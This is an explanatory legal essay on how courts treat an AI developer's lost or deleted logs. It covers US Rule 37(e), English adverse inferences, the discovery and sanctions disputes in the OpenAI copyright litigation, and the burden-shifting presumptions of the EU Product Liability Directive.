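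1. **Duty to preserve.** The party must have had a duty to keep the information when it was lost. The duty begins when the party should expect a lawsuit to which the information is relevant. If the developer in the Ohio case deletes request logs after 30 days, the log for 20 March disappears on 19 April. A preservation letter sent on 2 May comes too late, unless the developer already had reason to expect a claim.
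2. **Reasonable steps.** The loss must result from a failure to take reasonable steps, which do not have to be perfect. A flood or a hacker may destroy logs despite sensible precautions. Leaving automatic deletion on after a preservation letter is much harder to excuse.
3. **Replacement.** The rule provides no remedy if the party can restore the information or replace it from another source. The history held by a feature-flag vendor might replace a developer's lost record of a rollout.
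4. **Prejudice.** The judge considers how much the loss harms the other side. Losing the only record of which version answered a user is serious, while losing one of three copies of a cloud bill is not. The rule does not assign the burden of proving prejudice to either side.
5. **Intent.** For the severest remedies, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Carelessness is not enough, even if it is gross.

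| Remedy | What the judge must find after steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Paying the other side's costs | Prejudice |
| Letting the jury hear evidence about the loss | Prejudice |
| Barring a party from relying on related evidence | Prejudice |
| Presuming that the lost information was unfavourable | Intent to deprive |
| Telling the jury that it may or must presume this | Intent to deprive |
| Dismissing the case or giving judgment by default | Intent to deprive |

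The remedies in the first three rows may go no further than necessary to cure the prejudice. According to the official note on the 2015 amendment, judges must not use them to achieve the effect of the last three.

The rule can also apply to altered records, because overwriting an entry destroys the original. In *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a New York court found that the plaintiffs had changed the addresses in their own emails to support a trademark claim. They argued that nothing was lost because copies with the original addresses survived. The judge disagreed because the conflict between the two versions cast doubt on both. He barred the plaintiffs from relying on their version and made them pay costs. A court might treat a developer that produces an edited change log the same way, even if an old backup turns up.

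Judges have disagreed about how strong the proof of intent must be. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that intent only has to be more likely than not.

### Adverse inferences in England

An **adverse inference** is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. English judges draw such inferences as part of weighing the evidence, without a list of steps like the one in Rule 37(e). In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal said that deliberately destroying evidence to hinder a claim damages a person's credibility. If the judge has difficulty deciding which account to accept, the judge may resolve the doubt against that person. But a judge who has a clear view of who is telling the truth does not have to presume anything.

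An adverse inference from missing logs does not reverse the burden of persuasion. If a developer deliberately deleted its March deployment log, and the other evidence fits both 17 and 24 March, a judge could choose the date that is worse for the developer. The deletion alone would not justify choosing a date in January that no evidence supports.

English judges can therefore respond more flexibly than American ones, who must find intent before they can presume that missing logs would have hurt the party that lost them. In both countries, it matters when the logs were deleted. In England's Business and Property Courts, a company that knows it may become a party to a case must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents. Routine deletion before that point is generally not misconduct.

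### The OpenAI copyright litigation

The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York has become a major test of how courts deal with an AI developer's missing logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations and groups of authors also brought cases. The news organisations object to the use of their articles in training and to ChatGPT repeating their text to users ("regurgitation").

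The lost records are users' conversations, which contain what ChatGPT wrote. They could date a change to the model only if each one also identified the version that answered. A developer can keep every set of weights and still lose the only evidence of what users received.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. She asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would, so Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order applied only from then on, more than 16 months after the New York Times had sued OpenAI.

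OpenAI (2025) filed an objection to the order to preserve user data on 3 June. Judge Sidney Stein rejected it on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, infringement looks rarer in the surviving chats than it was. People also delete chats for ordinary reasons, so the size of this bias is unknown.

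Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that the two sides agreed to end the broad duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from certain listed accounts.

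### From 20 million logs to 88 million

The news organisations wanted a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024 but accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for the plaintiffs' work. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected that offer. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected to her orders to give the sample to the news organisations and the authors.

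Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections for users that Wang had relied on: the small size of the sample compared with tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties may use the material.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the order covers 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against regurgitation. The order, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), names two "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs. The figure of 78 million given elsewhere refers only to the larger reservoir.

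Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness, Vinnie Monaco, had not been properly prepared for his deposition, and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) gives his topics as regurgitation and "Project Giraffe", an internal OpenAI project. Monaco testified again on 8 April.

### Why the filter's date matters

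The filter is only one part of ChatGPT's configuration, but it greatly affects the evidence. Chats from before the filter show how often the model repeated articles when nothing stopped it, while later chats show only the output that got past the filter.

A sample that mixes the two periods can mislead. Suppose ChatGPT repeated an article in 10 of every million chats before the filter and in 1 of every million afterwards, with the same traffic every month. These numbers are invented. Over 24 months, the average depends on when the filter arrived:

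after 6 months: (6 × 10 + 18 × 1) ÷ 24 = 3.25 per million

after 18 months: (18 × 10 + 6 × 1) ÷ 24 = 7.75 per million

The model is the same in both cases, so an expert measuring its behaviour has to split the sample at the filter's date.

MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* quotes the news organisations as saying that, after they sued, OpenAI added "blocks and filters" aimed at their work. If so, the date that separates the original model from the altered one may differ for each newspaper.

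The reservoirs can help date the filter. In their motion for sanctions, the news organisations say that OpenAI had collected the 78 million chats by June 2023 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If none of those chats passed through the filter, it was introduced no earlier than the date of the latest one.

### The sanctions motion of 9 July 2026

The motion accuses OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and chats for the plaintiffs' work. The accusation depends on Monaco's April testimony, much of which is redacted in the public copy. Most of the motion's claims are still allegations.

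| Issue | What the news organisations allege | OpenAI's position | What the court has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion before the May 2025 order | OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all logs from its interface for software developers | Users' choices and privacy laws called for deletions | No finding of misconduct |
| Deletion after the order | OpenAI took no steps to comply | It did not violate the order | Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue" in February 2026 |
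| Ability to search chats | OpenAI already had search tools and a searchable set of 78 million | It did not misrepresent its abilities | No finding |
| Monaco's first deposition | OpenAI obstructed it | It disputes the wider claim that it blocked the exchange of evidence | He was poorly prepared, and the objections impeded questioning |
| The first version of the 20 million logs | More than 19 billion redactions made it useless | It described the redactions as "intentionally robust" | Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing |

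OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The News Plaintiffs say it had also replaced 10% of the chats originally chosen for the sample, half because it had deleted the originals and half because of a processing error. The only exact figure they give for the processing error is 731,402 chats, or 3.7% of 20 million.

The news outlets want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, instruct the jury on these findings, and award them their costs. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

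OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and presents its resistance as a defence of users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in its formal answer the company denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the motion is an "end run around proving their case". Moreno dates the answer to Friday 14 August, but MLex's summary is timestamped 23:31 GMT on Thursday, so OpenAI probably filed it a day earlier.

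The search dispute partly depends on what OpenAI meant. In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI's systems had no way to search "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content. That statement is hard to defend if the company had already searched 78 million chats. OpenAI later made the narrower claim that it could not search all its outputs for any training data. That could be true, since 78 million chats would be less than 1% of the total even if there were only ten billion. A candid company would still have mentioned the smaller set during the months the parties spent negotiating a sample.

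Claims about deleted chats and claims about compressed chats also differ under Rule 37(e), though the motion often combines them. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI "deleted or compressed" billions of chats, but a compressed chat still exists. OpenAI estimated the cost of retrieving and decompressing the 20 million, so the compressed chats may be restorable at a price. The strongest claims under the rule concern chats that are permanently gone, especially any deleted after the order.

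A finding that the lost chats would have shown widespread copying closely resembles a presumption that they were unfavourable, which Rule 37(e) allows only if there was intent to deprive. The News Plaintiffs argue that they can prove this intent. They also rely on Rule 37(b), which lets a court treat facts as established when a party disobeys an order, without proof of intent. That argument depends on whether OpenAI complied with the May order. As a last resort, they invoke the court's inherent power to punish bad faith. This argument is weak for lost data, because the official note on the 2015 amendment rules out using that power to avoid the requirements of Rule 37(e). It is more promising for the claim that OpenAI misled the court.

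*OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Wang asked the parties in July to propose a timetable for their arguments. No ruling on the sanctions motion was known by early December 2026. The rest of the litigation has continued, and the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs asked on 4 September for judgment without a trial.

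The authors also complain about missing data and, according to the News Plaintiffs' motion, plan a separate motion over it. OpenAI had deleted data taken from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Such messages can show when and why data was deleted, even if the data itself is gone.

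### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Europe has gone further towards putting the burden on the company with the records. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim under it, so the New York Times could not.

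The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

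The date of an update can decide which rules apply. According to the directive's recitals, a substantially modified product counts as coming to market when the modification is made, including through a software update. A chatbot available since 2025 stays under the old rules if it is substantially updated on 8 December 2026, but comes under the new ones if the same update is made on 10 December. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

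The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help in several ways:

| What the claimant shows | Effect |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal |
| The developer failed to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect |
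| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The court presumes a defect |
| The product is defective, and this kind of defect typically causes such damage | The court presumes the causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the link or both |

The developer can rebut each presumption. According to the recitals, a company may have to compile documents for disclosure from what it already holds. A court could therefore order a developer to assemble a version history from tickets, deployment records and routing logs. The recitals also cite a product's lack of legally required logging as an example of breaking a safety rule.

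A developer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, and it could argue that this excludes a log it lawfully deleted. The claimant might then argue instead that its case is excessively difficult to prove, but would still have to show that a defect was likely. National courts will have to decide how to treat a developer that deleted the log after it should have expected a claim.

Under the directive, a developer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product came to market. It loses this defence if the defect results from something within its control, such as a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. For example, a developer that removes a chatbot's medical filter in March cannot avoid liability by proving that the chatbot was safe when it was released in January.

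The EU's product liability rules may not cover wrong advice from a chatbot. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The new directive's recitals also exclude information as such. A developer may therefore argue that bad advice on a dose is just information, while the patient will argue that the software producing it was defective. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the software produced the advice itself, whereas the newspaper only printed what a columnist wrote. No court has settled the point for chatbots.

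### Should the burden fall on whoever controls the logs?

The argument for shifting the burden to the developer starts with unequal access to evidence, which Baroness Kidron raised against the English presumption that computers work correctly. The developer also chooses what to record and how long to keep it. If a missing log leaves the date of an alteration uncertain and the user bears the burden of persuasion, the developer benefits from its own poor records. *Valcin* and the Product Liability Directive both respond to this imbalance.

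Cost is a serious objection to keeping every conversation, but a much weaker one to keeping the records that date a change. A log line with the time, a random request number and the hash of the model version used might be 200 bytes. At a billion requests a day, a year of these lines comes to 73 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping that year's lines for another year would cost about $17,500. Building and searching the system would add to that, but a large developer could hardly claim that the total was unaffordable.

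The same version record would ease the conflict with privacy, because it needs no conversation text. The OpenAI orders affected people who had deleted private chats and had nothing to do with the case. Stein gave their privacy less weight because they had voluntarily shared the chats with OpenAI, but people also ask chatbots about private matters such as illness. With a version record, the user can supply the request number from a saved chat, and the developer can look up the version. That would be enough for the woman in Ohio, but it would not have been enough for the news organisations, which needed to know what ChatGPT wrote.

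Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees the evidence than to withhold it. Courts can restrict access to lawyers and experts, and the directive requires them to protect trade secrets when they order disclosure. But tight restrictions can make inspection harder. In the OpenAI case, the plaintiffs' experts had to travel to a room in San Francisco to search the training data, and the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's engineers erased some of the experts' work there.

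The hardest objection to penalising developers for missing logs is that logs can be lost innocently. A power cut can destroy the last entries of a properly kept log, and a small developer may delete logs on a reasonable schedule long before anyone complains. If developers lost their case over any gap, claimants would have a reason to look for gaps instead of proving their own case, as OpenAI accuses the news organisations of doing. Penalising only lost logs also risks rewarding developers that record nothing, so the penalty works properly only alongside a duty to create and keep logs.

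The European Commission proposed another shift in its 2022 draft directive on AI liability. The directive would have let courts presume that a company broke its duty of care if it refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims that depend on fault still follow national rules.

A more limited shift would meet most of the objections. Once a user has credible evidence that a record is false or missing, the developer should have to produce its other records and explain the problem. The burden of persuasion should shift only if the developer had a duty to keep the record and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. Even then, the court should presume only what the other evidence allows. Suppose outside records show that a hiring system was redesigned between 30 November and 3 December 2027, and the developer carelessly lost the log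 that would have settled the day. The court could presume 3 December, and the developer would lose its exemption, but the court should not presume a date in January. A developer that had lodged a hash of its deployment log with an outside witness each day, and kept a backup of the entries, could rebut the presumption by producing the backup.
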